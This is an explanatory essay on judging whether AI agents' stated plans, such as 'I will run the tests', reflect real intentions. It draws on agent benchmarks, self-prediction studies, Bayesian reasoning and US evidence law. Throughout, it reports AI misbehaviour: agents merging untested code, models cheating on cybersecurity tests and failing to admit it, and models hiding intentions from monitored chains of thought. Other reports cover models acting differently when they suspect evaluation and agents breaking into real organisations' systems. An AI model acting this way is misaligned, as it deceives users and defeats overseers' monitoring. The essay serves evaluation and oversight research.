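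A program decided whether each run had kept to its plan. It removed anything from the plan that didn't call for an action, then looked for an action in the run to match each remaining step. A run passed only if every remaining step had a match in the plan's order, though the agent could do other things in between. For example, one plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it in the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent had to visit a second countertop to find the mug, but its run still passed. The program didn't check whether actions succeeded, so a similar rule for coding agents would accept a test command that crashed.

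According to the paper's summary, agents kept to their plans in 22–45% of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, although its detailed results put Gemma at only 12% on SWE-bench. Agents did better on WebArena, at 42–68% in the detailed results and 66–69% in the text. Oota and colleagues attribute this to shorter plans, but in the detailed results the WebArena plans are about as long as the others, and agents kept to 40–64% of those with six or seven steps. Something else about these tasks probably made the plans easier to follow.

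Agents kept to long plans less often than short ones. On the household chores, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Part of this drop is expected, because missing one step is enough to fail a run and longer plans have more steps to miss. An agent with an independent 80% chance of carrying out each step would complete 33% of five-step plans (0.8⁵) and 21% of seven-step plans (0.8⁷). DeepSeek's rate fell from 37% to 21%, roughly in line with this calculation. Gemma's fell from 50% to 5%, so it seems to have become less reliable at each step as well. It may have lost track of the longer plans, or run out of the 24 actions that the researchers allowed.

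These percentages are rough. Two people read 100 of the household runs and agreed on whether the agent had kept to its plan in only 71 of them. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.35, and the program's agreement with each of them scored 0.31 and 0.34. The people and the program that labelled actions for Liu and colleagues scored 0.99, but they only had to say whether each action was a search, a test or a change to the code. An evaluator will therefore get more reliable results from asking whether the agent ran a test command before it merged than from asking whether it broadly followed its plan.

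Partial credit can also hide the step that matters. Liu and colleagues scored each run by the formula

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share that it first reached in the right sequence. Fidelity falls below 1 if the agent adds phases outside the plan. An agent that finds the code, changes it and submits it without testing has carried out two of the four phases, in the right order. Its score is the cube root of the product of the three measures, (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.63. If the agent skipped testing on every task in this way, its average would also be 0.63, and a manager who saw only that average might suppose that it usually tested its work.

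Oota and colleagues found that agents often did better when they stuck to a plan, though agents can have good reasons to depart from one. DeepSeek completed 44% of the household chores with no written plan and 48% with a plan it was free to ignore, so merely having a plan in its input seems to have helped little. It completed 84% when separate software took it through a plan's subgoals in order, although that software also changed how the model worked on each subgoal. Another model graded the plans for quality, but its grades had almost no relation to whether the agent succeeded, with correlations of at most 0.18.

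### Plans that could not have worked

An agent may fail to carry out a plan because the plan was impossible. Researchers in automated planning have an exact test for whether a plan can work. They represent a task as a starting state, a set of actions that turn one state into another, and a set of goal states. A plan is a list of actions. It is executable if each action is possible in the state reached just before it, and valid if it also ends in a goal state. "Run the tests, then merge" is not a valid plan if the test server is down and no step restarts it.

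*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) applied this definition to 50 tasks, ten of which were impossible. The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering parcels and assigning hospital patients to beds. The models read ordinary English descriptions, and software checked every action against a formal version of the task that the models could not see.

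GPT-4o did best when models had to give the whole plan at once, writing valid plans for 31 of the 40 possible tasks (78%). It also did best when models acted step by step and any impossible action ended the attempt, succeeding on 16 of 40 (40%). The researchers proved that an agent acting step by step could always do at least as well by writing out the whole plan first and then following it. The agents could also check the current state before each action, but they did so only 7% of the time.

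The models recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts (9%), and they called a possible task impossible in only one of 1,440. If a model like these said "I will run the tests", that would be little reason to think the project had any working tests.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, all from 2024 and early 2025, and deliberately left out models trained to reason at length. The tested models are far behind the best current ones, so their success rates are a poor guide to what agents can do now. But the definition of a valid plan doesn't depend on the model, and an evaluator can apply it to any task whose rules are precise enough to write down.

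### Asking a model how it would behave

A user could also ask an agent what it usually does. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how accurately models answer such questions, using nine sets of tests that covered behaviour such as lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. In one set, they recorded for each academic subject how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates. The study included small models and three much larger ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

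When a model correctly predicts that it gives in more often on law than on arithmetic, the prediction may be based only on how AI models tend to behave. Someone who predicts that they will be sleepier after lunch than before it will probably be right, but only because most people are. To check for this, Blandfort and Pawar also asked each model the same questions about capable AI agents in general, and tested whether other models' answers about *themselves* predicted that model's behaviour. The table gives the average correlations.

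| What the models saw | Model's answers about itself | Model's answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself was therefore no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Its answers also fitted other models' behaviour (a correlation of 0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). When Blandfort and Pawar showed models records of their own past behaviour, the models' predictions improved to 0.19, but a separate model that read the same records reached 0.28. The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which reached 0.53.

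The models were poor at predicting themselves even in the tests of whether agents followed a company's rules, where their behaviour differed a great deal. A lack of distinctive behaviour therefore can't explain all of their poor predictions, though it might explain some, because the models differed little in other tests, such as those that measured which subjects a model found hard. The larger models were not detectably better at predicting themselves than the small ones, although the margin of error allows for a modest improvement.

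Models gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. In the six sets of tests where a high rate was harmful, they estimated their own rates at an average of 15 percentage points below those of agents in general. The gap fell to 9 points when they saw the exact questions. Where a high rate was good, they rated themselves higher. This is a reason for users to be cautious about a coding agent's assurance that it would never skip the tests. They might get a more realistic answer by asking how often coding agents in general skip them.

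Earlier work had suggested that models know themselves better than this. Singh and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers. These models did better than other models trained to make the same predictions, and Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of privileged access. A later paper, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suggests a simpler explanation.

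As Lindsey summarises the 2025 paper's result, models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. Once the researchers accounted for how similar two models' predictions were, models had no further advantage in predicting themselves. Identical twins might predict each other's choices well for a similar reason, without access to each other's minds.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training. They didn't get better at predicting other kinds of behaviour.

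Some newer results are more favourable to self-knowledge. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict features of their own answers, such as the fifth word or the side they would take in an ethical dilemma, without writing out any reasoning. On average, models predicted their own answers better than other models did (p = 0.021). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by outside models did, even when those models were stronger.

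The evidence on stated preferences is also mixed. Blandfort and Pawar cite several studies in which models' stated preferences or values predicted what they did in particular settings, and Smolin and Wilder found that capable models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions. But a model can answer consistently and still act differently. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between seven models' preferences and their behaviour, even though a single ranking of outcomes for each model correctly predicted 94% of its further choices between outcomes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict their choices in the last round of economic games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models themselves would end up with.

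The favourable results mostly concern a model's answer to a single prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about habits across many situations. A model can partly predict its next answer from the prompt, but no single prompt contains its habits. Blandfort and Pawar's findings apply directly to "I always run the tests", because it is a claim about a habit. "I will run the tests before I merge this change" is about one task in the agent's context, and making the statement may influence what the agent does. Such a statement could be more reliable than a claim about a habit, especially if the agent is about to merge, but only a comparison with the log can show whether it is.

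### Reading a mismatch

Suppose the agent said it would run the tests, but the log shows that it merged the change without a completed test run. One log is seldom enough to explain why. But an evaluator can save the agent's text and files at some point and run it again from there with one thing changed, which is impossible with a person. Each version needs many runs because the model's outputs vary.

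The agent may have been unable to run the tests. If so, the log will probably show failed attempts, such as a test command that returned an error and then a server restart. If the log shows no attempts, the evaluator can return to the moment before the merge and tell the agent to run the tests immediately. If it succeeds, inability wasn't the problem. Even if the agent couldn't run the tests, the evaluator still has to explain the merge, because the agent said it would test before merging and could have kept its word by not merging.

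The agent may instead have learned something that gave it a reason to change its plan. Perhaps the user wrote that the company's website was down and the fix had to go out at once, or the agent noticed that it had changed only a comment. The evaluator can remove the user's message and run the agent again. If the agent now usually runs the tests, the message probably led it to change its plan. On Bratman's theory, the agent could still have really intended to follow the original plan, because intentions should give way when there is good reason to reconsider them. GPT-5 mini may have been adapting in this way in Liu and colleagues' study. It often skipped the test that reproduces the fault when the problem was easy, and followed the plan more closely when the problem was hard. An agent that changes its plan should still tell the user, who may be relying on the original one.

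A third possibility is that the agent had the intention and lost it. This is likely if it began to prepare, for instance by checking that the test server was up, and then spent fifty commands on something else. Liu and colleagues suspect that plans lose influence as error messages and file contents pile up after them. When they repeated the plan every five steps, the agents repaired more faults, and DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely. But a reminder is an imperfect check, because an agent that never meant to run the tests might treat it as a new instruction. A better check is to shorten the work between the plan and the merge without mentioning tests. If the agent usually runs the tests after five commands but not after fifty, it probably lost track of the plan.

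The agent may have had only a tendency to write that it would run the tests, and no intention to run them. In that case, it won't prepare to run them even immediately after writing the sentence. It won't look for another way to run them if the server is down, and it will readily accept a task that leaves no time for testing. The evaluator can also replace the sentence with "I will merge the change now" and let the agent continue from there. If the agent tests equally often with either sentence, the sentence doesn't affect whether it tests. The agent could still have intended to test, since one internal state could have led it both to write the sentence and to run the tests. But if it rarely tests with either sentence, and never prepares to, there is no sign that it intended to.

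Finally, the agent may have been insincere. If it is capable of intentions, stating a plan without intending to carry it out is already insincere, but it is more worrying if the agent had decided to skip the tests and said it would run them. Evidence of this would be a contrary plan that existed when it made the statement. Its chain of thought might read, "The tests take too long, but the user will want to hear that I'm running them." A monitor of its activations might detect a similar plan. The evaluator could also tell some copies of the agent, before they state a plan, that the user reads the logs, and tell others that nobody does. If both groups promise to run the tests but only the first group runs them, forgetfulness is an unlikely explanation. It would also suggest insincerity if the agent falsely reported "All tests passed" in its final message, though a careless model might write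 that out of habit.

Asking the agent what happened is a poor way to check whether it followed its plan. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). All five sometimes cheated, for example by looking up answers online. When AISI asked them about it, they identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often didn't discuss the cheating either. An agent's denial that it skipped the tests therefore doesn't show that it ran them. AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone, so failing to admit a skipped test is also weak evidence of insincerity.

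### When the system suspects a test

These comparisons are most useful if the agent behaves in a test as it does in ordinary work. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that detects an evaluation may behave either better or worse than it would in real use. An agent might run the software tests only because it thinks an evaluator is watching, or skip them because merging faulty code into a pretend project harms nobody.

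Current models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

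To learn whether a model can tell tests from real work, researchers need to compare how often it suspects it is being tested in each. A high rate during tests isn't enough, because the model might be just as suspicious when working for customers, and it might then behave the same way in both. Realistic tests can make the distinction harder. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company, and the models they tested did little better than chance at telling these from real use. But the newest of those models was an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and more recent ones may be better at telling the difference.

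A low rate of suspicion isn't necessarily reassuring either. Researchers usually measure suspicion by having another model search the chain of thought for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that the rates found this way may be unreliable, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also describes the evidence as mixed on how much models change their behavior when they suspect they are being tested. Knecht and colleagues added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of models whose weights are public, and found little effect on their answers. But Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being evaluated made models less likely to take covert actions, and Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety test. *Evaluation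 Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than one percentage point depending on whether they thought they were being watched.

Believing that a situation is unreal can also make a model less careful. Anthropic investigated four security incidents that occurred during Claude's cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. If a coding agent merges untested code because it thinks the project is fake, it has misjudged the situation, and the evaluator shouldn't treat the mismatch between its stated plan and its action as evidence that it would mislead a real user.

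Researchers with access to a model's activations can sometimes keep its suspicion of being evaluated from changing its behaviour. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised an evaluation, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the evaluation as it did with real users. Without that access, the best check is to apply the same rule to logs of ordinary work. Suppose an agent that says it will run the tests does so in 95 out of 100 evaluations, but in only 70 out of 100 real tasks of similar difficulty. A user should then rely on the 70% figure, whether or not the agent ever wrote that it suspected an evaluation.

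## Weighing a stated plan as evidence of intent

A log shows whether an agent followed its plan, but only after the agent has acted. A user who reads "I will run the tests before I merge the change" has to judge beforehand how likely the agent is to intend to run them. The sentence is evidence of that intention only to the extent that the agent is more likely to write it if it intends to run the tests than if it doesn't. Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the sentence is not evidence either way.

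### Updating an estimate

The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't. Bayes' theorem then gives

odds after the statement = odds before × Pr(statement | intention) / Pr(statement | no intention).

As an illustration, suppose the user starts with a probability of 0.60 that the agent intends to run the tests. Suppose also that the probability of the agent saying it will run them is 0.95 if it intends to and 0.80 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so the statement raises the odds from 1.5 to about 1.78. The user's estimate therefore rises only from 0.60 to about 0.64.

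We can get the same answer by counting. Of 1,000 such agents, 600 have the intention, and 570 of them say so. But 320 of the 400 without it also claim to have it, so only 570 of the 890 agents that claim the intention have it.

The statement is such weak evidence because an agent without the intention would still make it with probability 0.80. Even if every agent with the intention announced it, the ratio would be only 1/0.80 = 1.25, and the estimate would reach 0.65. Silence would be stronger evidence. Only 30 of the agents with the intention say nothing, compared with 80 of those without it, so if the agent doesn't mention tests, the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.27.

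Now suppose the user sees the agent open the test runner, the program that runs the tests. An agent that has announced the tests does this with probability 0.90 if it intends to run them and 0.20 if it doesn't, perhaps to read old results. That leaves 513 agents with the intention and 64 without it, so the estimate rises to about 0.89. The drafting notes to the American rules of evidence, in the United States Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), also describe actions as usually less open to fabrication than words. They add that the weight of an action depends on the person's motives and on whether the person was relying on what the action is supposed to show.

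The 0.20 has to describe agents that have already written the sentence, because the sentence stays in their input and may prompt them to open the test runner. If the sentence raised the figure to 0.40, the estimate would fall from 0.89 to 0.80.

In practice, nobody can look up which of the 1,000 agents had the intention. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples of AI behaviour they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, because the labels depend on what a model believes and wants. An evaluator can use conduct as a substitute for intention, by dividing past runs into those where the agent ran the tests and those where it could have but didn't, then counting the announcements in each group. Some runs will end up in the wrong group, such as those where the agent had the intention and lost it.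 But many users care more about whether the agent will run the tests than about what it intends.

### Plans that make the agent look bad

Suppose the agent instead writes, "I'm going to skip the tests." If we ignore agents that haven't decided either way, the prior probability that it intends to skip them is 0.40. It writes this sentence with probability 0.30 if it intends to skip the tests and 0.01 if it doesn't. Of 1,000 such agents, 120 of the 400 that intend to skip the tests write the sentence, as do 6 of the other 600. The estimate therefore rises from 0.40 to 120/126, or about 0.95.

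This statement is much stronger evidence than the promise to test. Its likelihood ratio is 30 because agents that don't intend to skip the tests have almost no reason to make it. But most agents that do intend to skip them never say so, so an agent's silence lowers the estimate only from 0.40 to 0.32.

Whether a plan is unflattering depends on the reader. If the user has been complaining that the tests waste time, "I'm going to skip the tests" may be just what an assistant eager to please would write. The probability of 0.01 would then be far too low.

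### Leading prompts and role-play

A prompt can also give an agent a reason to state a bad plan. The user might ask it to play a reckless engineer, or ask, "Which checks are you going to skip?" The table shows how the estimate changes as the statement becomes more common among agents that intend to run the tests. The prior stays at 0.40, and the probability of the statement among agents that don't intend to run them stays at 0.30.

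| Probability of "I'm going to skip the tests" without that intention | Likelihood ratio | Estimate that the agent intends to skip them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 30 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.40 |

The prompt may also make agents that do intend to skip the tests more likely to say so. But if the two probabilities rise to 0.90 and 0.80, the ratio is still only 1.125, and the estimate is 0.43.

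*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this problem with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between a chimp called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Decades earlier, a horse called Clever Hans had seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof, but his trainer was unknowingly cueing him when to respond. The paper describes a similar risk in research on whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. In one study, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then reported that it sometimes did so by unethical means.

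They recommend control conditions. For the coding agent, an evaluator could give the same leading prompt to many copies and count how many of the copies that ran the tests had said they would skip them. That count is an estimate of the figure in the first column of the table.

Researchers often use role-play because the default assistant is reluctant to deceive. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character intends to mislead anyone or is just following instructions in a fiction. They also show that a prompt can sometimes change what a model seems to believe. An agent that plans to merge before testing may be neither careless nor dishonest if its prompt says the project runs its tests after merging.

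A prompt can also create the intention that an agent then states. An agent told to play a reckless engineer may say it will skip the tests and then skip them. Its statement is a good guide to what it does in that run, but a poor one to how it behaves for users who give no such instruction.

### Two texts from one source

Suppose the agent writes "I'll skip the tests" in its chain of thought and then again in its message to the user. It is tempting to count this as two pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 30. Multiplying them gives 900, and the estimate rises above 0.99. But that is correct only if the two texts are independent, given what the agent intends. In general, if *C* is the chain of thought, *F* the final message and *I* the intention, the combined ratio is

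[Pr(*C* | *I*) / Pr(*C* | not *I*)] × [Pr(*F* | *C*, *I*) / Pr(*F* | *C*, not *I*)].

The model's chain of thought is part of its input when it writes its message. If the chain of thought says it will skip the tests, the message may well repeat this whatever the model intends. If the probability of repeating it is 0.9 whether or not the model intends to skip them, the second likelihood ratio is 1, so the message adds no evidence and the estimate stays at 0.95. A leading prompt weakens the evidence further because it affects both texts.

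A model's chain of thought and its message can be more revealing when they disagree. If the chain of thought says "the tests take too long" and the message promises to run them, there is an obvious reason for the message, but not the chain of thought, to sound good. But the chain of thought may be incomplete. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues describe, models changed their answers because of a hint but mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases. Smith and colleagues considered it sound to judge the models of 2025 by their chains of thought, but doubted that this would always be enough.

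A second piece of evidence adds more if it would be wrong for different reasons than the first. For example, a leading question is less likely to make a system reserve a test server than to make it state its plan again. The records also have to be accurate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (August 2026), of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, inferred agents' motives from their written reasoning even though some of the records were unreliable.

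### Training an agent to announce good plans

Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden when its owner lets it out. The dog may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without trying to fool anyone. Because the owner has responded to the whine, the dog now often whines when it doesn't need to go, so whining is weaker evidence that it does.

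The same can happen when developers reward an agent for stating careful plans. Suppose that before this training, the agent announced the tests with probability 0.70 if it intended to run them and 0.10 if it didn't. A user who initially put the probability that it intended to run them at 0.60 would have raised that estimate to 0.91 after an announcement. If training raises the probabilities of an announcement to 0.95 and 0.80, the same announcement raises the user's estimate only to 0.64.

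The training may also make the agent more careful. If it raises the share of agents that intend to run the tests from 0.60 to 0.90, a user who reads the announcement will again reach an estimate of 0.91. But the estimate was already 0.90 before the agent said anything, so nearly all the user's confidence should come from knowing how such agents behave rather than from the announcement.

Training can also remove admissions. Summerfield and colleagues describe evidence that models learned to leave their intentions out of their chains of thought when researchers monitored those chains to stop them cheating. Suppose that training of this kind reduces the probability of admitting a plan to skip the tests from 0.30 to 0.02, and that of a false admission from 0.01 to 0.001. An admission would still be strong evidence, with a ratio of 20, but only 8 of the 400 agents that intend to skip the tests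 would make one, compared with 120 before. An evaluator who saw fewer admissions might wrongly conclude that the agents had improved.

### Evidence without belief

These calculations require only a difference between two probabilities, so they work even if the agent doesn't believe what it writes. If the agent has no intentions either, the user can replace "intends to run the tests" with "is disposed to run the tests, even if the usual command fails" and do the same calculation.

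In his longest "sentence", which was 16 signs long, the chimpanzee Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. The signs had none of the structure of human language, so they were poor evidence that he understood grammar, and he may only have learned that making signs brought food sooner. They were still good evidence that he wanted the orange.

Without sincerity, though, it is harder to know when an agent's stated plans will keep matching what it does. An honest engineer's plans should remain good evidence when she moves to another project, because she is still trying not to mislead people. If an agent's plans match its actions only because the two often appeared together in its training examples, the match may disappear on an unfamiliar project or after the developer updates the model, so the user has to measure it again.

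### Statements of intention in court

Courts have long had to decide what a statement of intention can prove. In March 1879 a man died from a gunshot at a camp in Kansas. Sallie Hillmon said he was her husband, John, and claimed on his life insurance. The insurers said John Hillmon was in hiding and that the body was that of Frederick Adolph Walters. Earlier that month, Walters had written from Wichita to his sister and his fiancée that he was about to leave with a man called Hillmon. Neither woman heard from Walters again.

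The trial judge kept the letters from the jury. In *Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Hillmon* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new trial, partly for that reason. It held that the letters were evidence that Walters had intended to leave Wichita with Hillmon, though not proof that he had left, and that his intention made it more probable that he did.

The letters to Walters's family were good evidence because it is hard to see why he would have written them if he didn't intend to go with Hillmon. He told his fiancée what Hillmon had promised to pay him, where they planned to go and what the journey would otherwise have cost. The justices required that the circumstances leave no suspicion of misrepresentation. They also quoted an English judge, Sir George Jessel, who had said in a case about a lost will that the strength of a statement of intention as evidence depends greatly on how soon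 the act follows it.

The federal rules of evidence now include a version of this principle. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside the current proceedings and offered as proof of what it asserts. American courts generally exclude it because the speaker wasn't under oath and the other side couldn't cross-examine them in front of the jury. But Rule 803(3), printed in the United States Code's *Rule 802. The Rule Against Hearsay* (2011), exempts statements of a person's present state of mind, including "motive, intent, or plan". With few exceptions, it doesn't cover statements of memory or belief offered to prove the fact remembered or believed. A court could therefore admit an engineer's remark "I will run the tests" under this rule, but not "I ran the tests". Wiseman, in *Federal Rule of Evidence 803(3) and the Criminal Defendant*, argues that courts must confine the Hillmon principle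 to statements that point only to future conduct.

Some courts are also wary of self-serving statements, so they exclude a defendant's claim to an innocent state of mind if the defendant had enough time after the alleged crime to invent it.

### Statements by machines

Rule 801 defines a declarant as "the person who made the statement", so what a coding agent writes isn't hearsay. An amendment to the rule took effect on 1 December 2026, but it didn't change this definition. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2026) changed only part (d) of the rule, which lists statements that don't count as hearsay.

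Even if the definition covered machines, a court would also have difficulty deciding whether a language model's statement was an assertion. According to the drafters' notes, nothing is an assertion unless someone intends it as one, and that intention "can scarcely be doubted" when people assert something in words. But people do doubt whether a language model has such an intention.

Jesse Furman, the judge who chairs the federal committee on evidence rules, gives a different reason for keeping AI outside the hearsay rule. Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee thinks AI output raises much the same reliability problems as expert testimony.

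The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different remedy. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements and use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit. A lawyer could then offer an agent's "I will run the tests" under the exception for statements about the speaker's state of mind, and the judge might have to decide whether the agent has a state of mind.

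The committee's own proposal, Rule 707, would apply a reliability test to AI output that a party offers without an expert. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but decided not to publish the new version for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. In October the committee consulted outside experts, who struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By November, officials were close to shelving the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

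Rule 707 probably wouldn't apply to a stated plan anyway. It covers output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, such as a judgement that two works of art are similar, and saying that one is going to run some tests takes no expertise. Judges would still ask whether the plan was relevant, which Furman describes as tending to make some important fact more or less probable. A plan meets that standard if its likelihood ratio is anything other than 1, so even the rise from 0.60 to 0.64 would be enough. The jury would then have to decide how much weight to give the plan.

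### Which of the courts' reasons apply to AI systems

The legal treatise section *§ 33.06 Present Mental Condition* gives several reasons for admitting people's statements about their present state of mind, including that the speaker doesn't have to remember anything. This reason applies at least as well to an agent, because the log can preserve its exact words. Walters's sister, by contrast, had lost his letter and had to recall what it said.

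Another reason is that people seldom misperceive their own thoughts. It is much less safe to assume this of language models, whose reports about their own states have proved unreliable in experiments. A model may also write a false plan without any motive to mislead, because the sentence is common in texts of that kind, and checking for a motive, as the justices did with Walters, would not catch this.

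The treatise also argues from necessity, because a person's own words may be the only evidence of what they intended. The justices made the same point about Walters, who was presumably dead. An evaluator with access to an agent can gather other evidence, for example by running it again with a different prompt. A customer who has only the agent's messages is closer to the position of Walters's fiancée.

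Timing matters for agents, as it did for Jessel. But the number of commands between the plan and the action may matter more than the number of hours, because agents can lose track of their plans.

The committee's comparison with expert evidence may be more useful than the hearsay exception, because it doesn't depend on what the agent was thinking. The note to the redrafted Rule 707 suggests that judges consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. For a coding agent, that would mean comparing its past announcements with what it did on similar projects, using logs that the agent couldn't edit.

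## Judging whether a developer's unverifiable statements express belief

Few customers can compare an agent's announcements with its conduct across hundreds of projects, so most rely on what its developer says about it. Many of these statements can be true or false even though outsiders can't check them, but a reader can at least look for signs that the developer believes them.

### Four kinds of statement

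Some statements describe a system's present aims. A company might write, for example, that its coding agent "aims to leave every project in working order". The blogger thezvi mentions a more consequential example in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. After Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from the letter.

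Claims that a system's risk is low are predictions, but a single outcome rarely refutes them. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1% and another at 10%. A year without a catastrophe would be 99% likely by the first estimate and 90% likely by the second, so it would barely favour the lower figure.

Developers also publish documents about how their systems are meant to behave. Anthropic trains its models using the constitution announced in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026). Under it, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining human oversight when its aims conflict. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises similar guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. These documents mainly prescribe behaviour. If Claude undermines oversight, Anthropic should change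 Claude and not the constitution, just as Anscombe's shopper should change what is in his basket and not his list. But the documents also describe the systems. For example, Anthropic justifies putting safety first by claiming that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

Companies also make promises about their own conduct. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that, after one of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. It is hard to hold a company to a promise to "slow" its work unless the promise includes a figure.

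| Statement | What it mainly does | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Our agent aims to leave every project in working order" | Describes the agent | Conduct or internal states that point to another aim |
| "The risk of catastrophe from our models is low" | Predicts | A catastrophe, or evidence that one was likely |
| "The agent should put safety first" | Prescribes | Reasons why it should do something else. Misconduct by the agent doesn't make the statement false |
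| "We will not release a model without these safeguards" | Commits the company | A release without them |

As with an agent's stated plan, one sentence can do several of these things, so a company shown to be wrong on one reading can say it meant another.

### Whether a company can believe anything

On the simplest account of group belief, a company believes whatever most of its members believe. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected with an example of two committees in a college residence, one for food and one for the library, with the same members. Every member privately thinks the residents eat too much starch. The library committee has no view about this, though the food committee may. The simple account also fits companies badly, since most of an AI developer's accountants and recruiters may never have considered whether its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model.

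Gilbert proposed that a group believes something when its members have jointly committed to believing it as a body. Members then owe it to one another to speak accordingly when they represent the group. This explains why an engineer who contradicts the company's risk report at a conference seems to have violated an obligation to colleagues, even if half of them privately agree, and why adding "speaking personally" makes the contradiction more acceptable.

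Christian List and Philip Pettit look instead at how an organisation forms the judgements on which it acts. Suppose three directors have to decide whether an agent is safe to release. They agree that it is if the tests would reveal dangerous goals, the tests revealed none, and the released version is the same as the tested one. Each director rejects a different one of these premises:

| | Tests would reveal dangerous goals | Tests revealed none | Same version | Safe to release |
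| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company votes on each premise and draws the conclusion from the results, it will judge that the agent is safe, although all three directors think there is no good case for that. List and Pettit argue that organisations need a procedure like this to keep their judgements consistent, and that a group can therefore hold views that few or none of its members share. This is a realistic worry about long safety documents. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, and a company could publish a report like that even if everyone who worked on it doubted a different chapter.

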